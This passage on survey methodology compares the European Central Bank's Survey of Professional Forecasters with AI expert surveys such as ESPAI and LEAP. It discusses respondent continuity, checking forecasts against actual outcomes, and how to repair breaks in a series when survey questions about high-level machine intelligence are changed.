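Economists also survey many of the same forecasters each round. *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF* (Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues) reports an average of 58 respondents per round, 16 of whom had answered more than 90% of all rounds. Researchers can therefore study how the same person responds to different bins. The mix of respondents still changes, and *Weighted Averages of Individual Measures of Uncertainty* (López-Pérez, 2015) corrects for this when estimating uncertainty in the euro area. ESPAI mostly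 recruits new people for each wave, so its researchers can rarely compare the same person's answers across waves.

Central bank surveys also have the advantage that their forecasts can be compared with published outcomes, which don't yet exist for HLMI forecasts. Knüppel and Pavlova used official inflation figures in arguing that inflation had not become more predictable in 2014, and in showing that forecasters' uncertainty was too low on average. Allayioti and colleagues similarly found that euro-area outcomes fell too often in the tails of forecasters' distributions.

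AI surveys could still compare a revised question with an unchanged one, but the two have to be closely related. GDP prices and core inflation usually respond to the same economic news, but ESPAI's forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022. If the organizers changed only the HLMI question, the answers about full automation would be a poor guide to what the HLMI forecasts would have been without the change.

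LEAP is better placed, because it surveys the same people every month and many of its questions have outcomes within a few years. But it mostly asks new questions. To repair a break the way economists do, it would have to repeat several closely related questions long enough to show how their answers normally move together.
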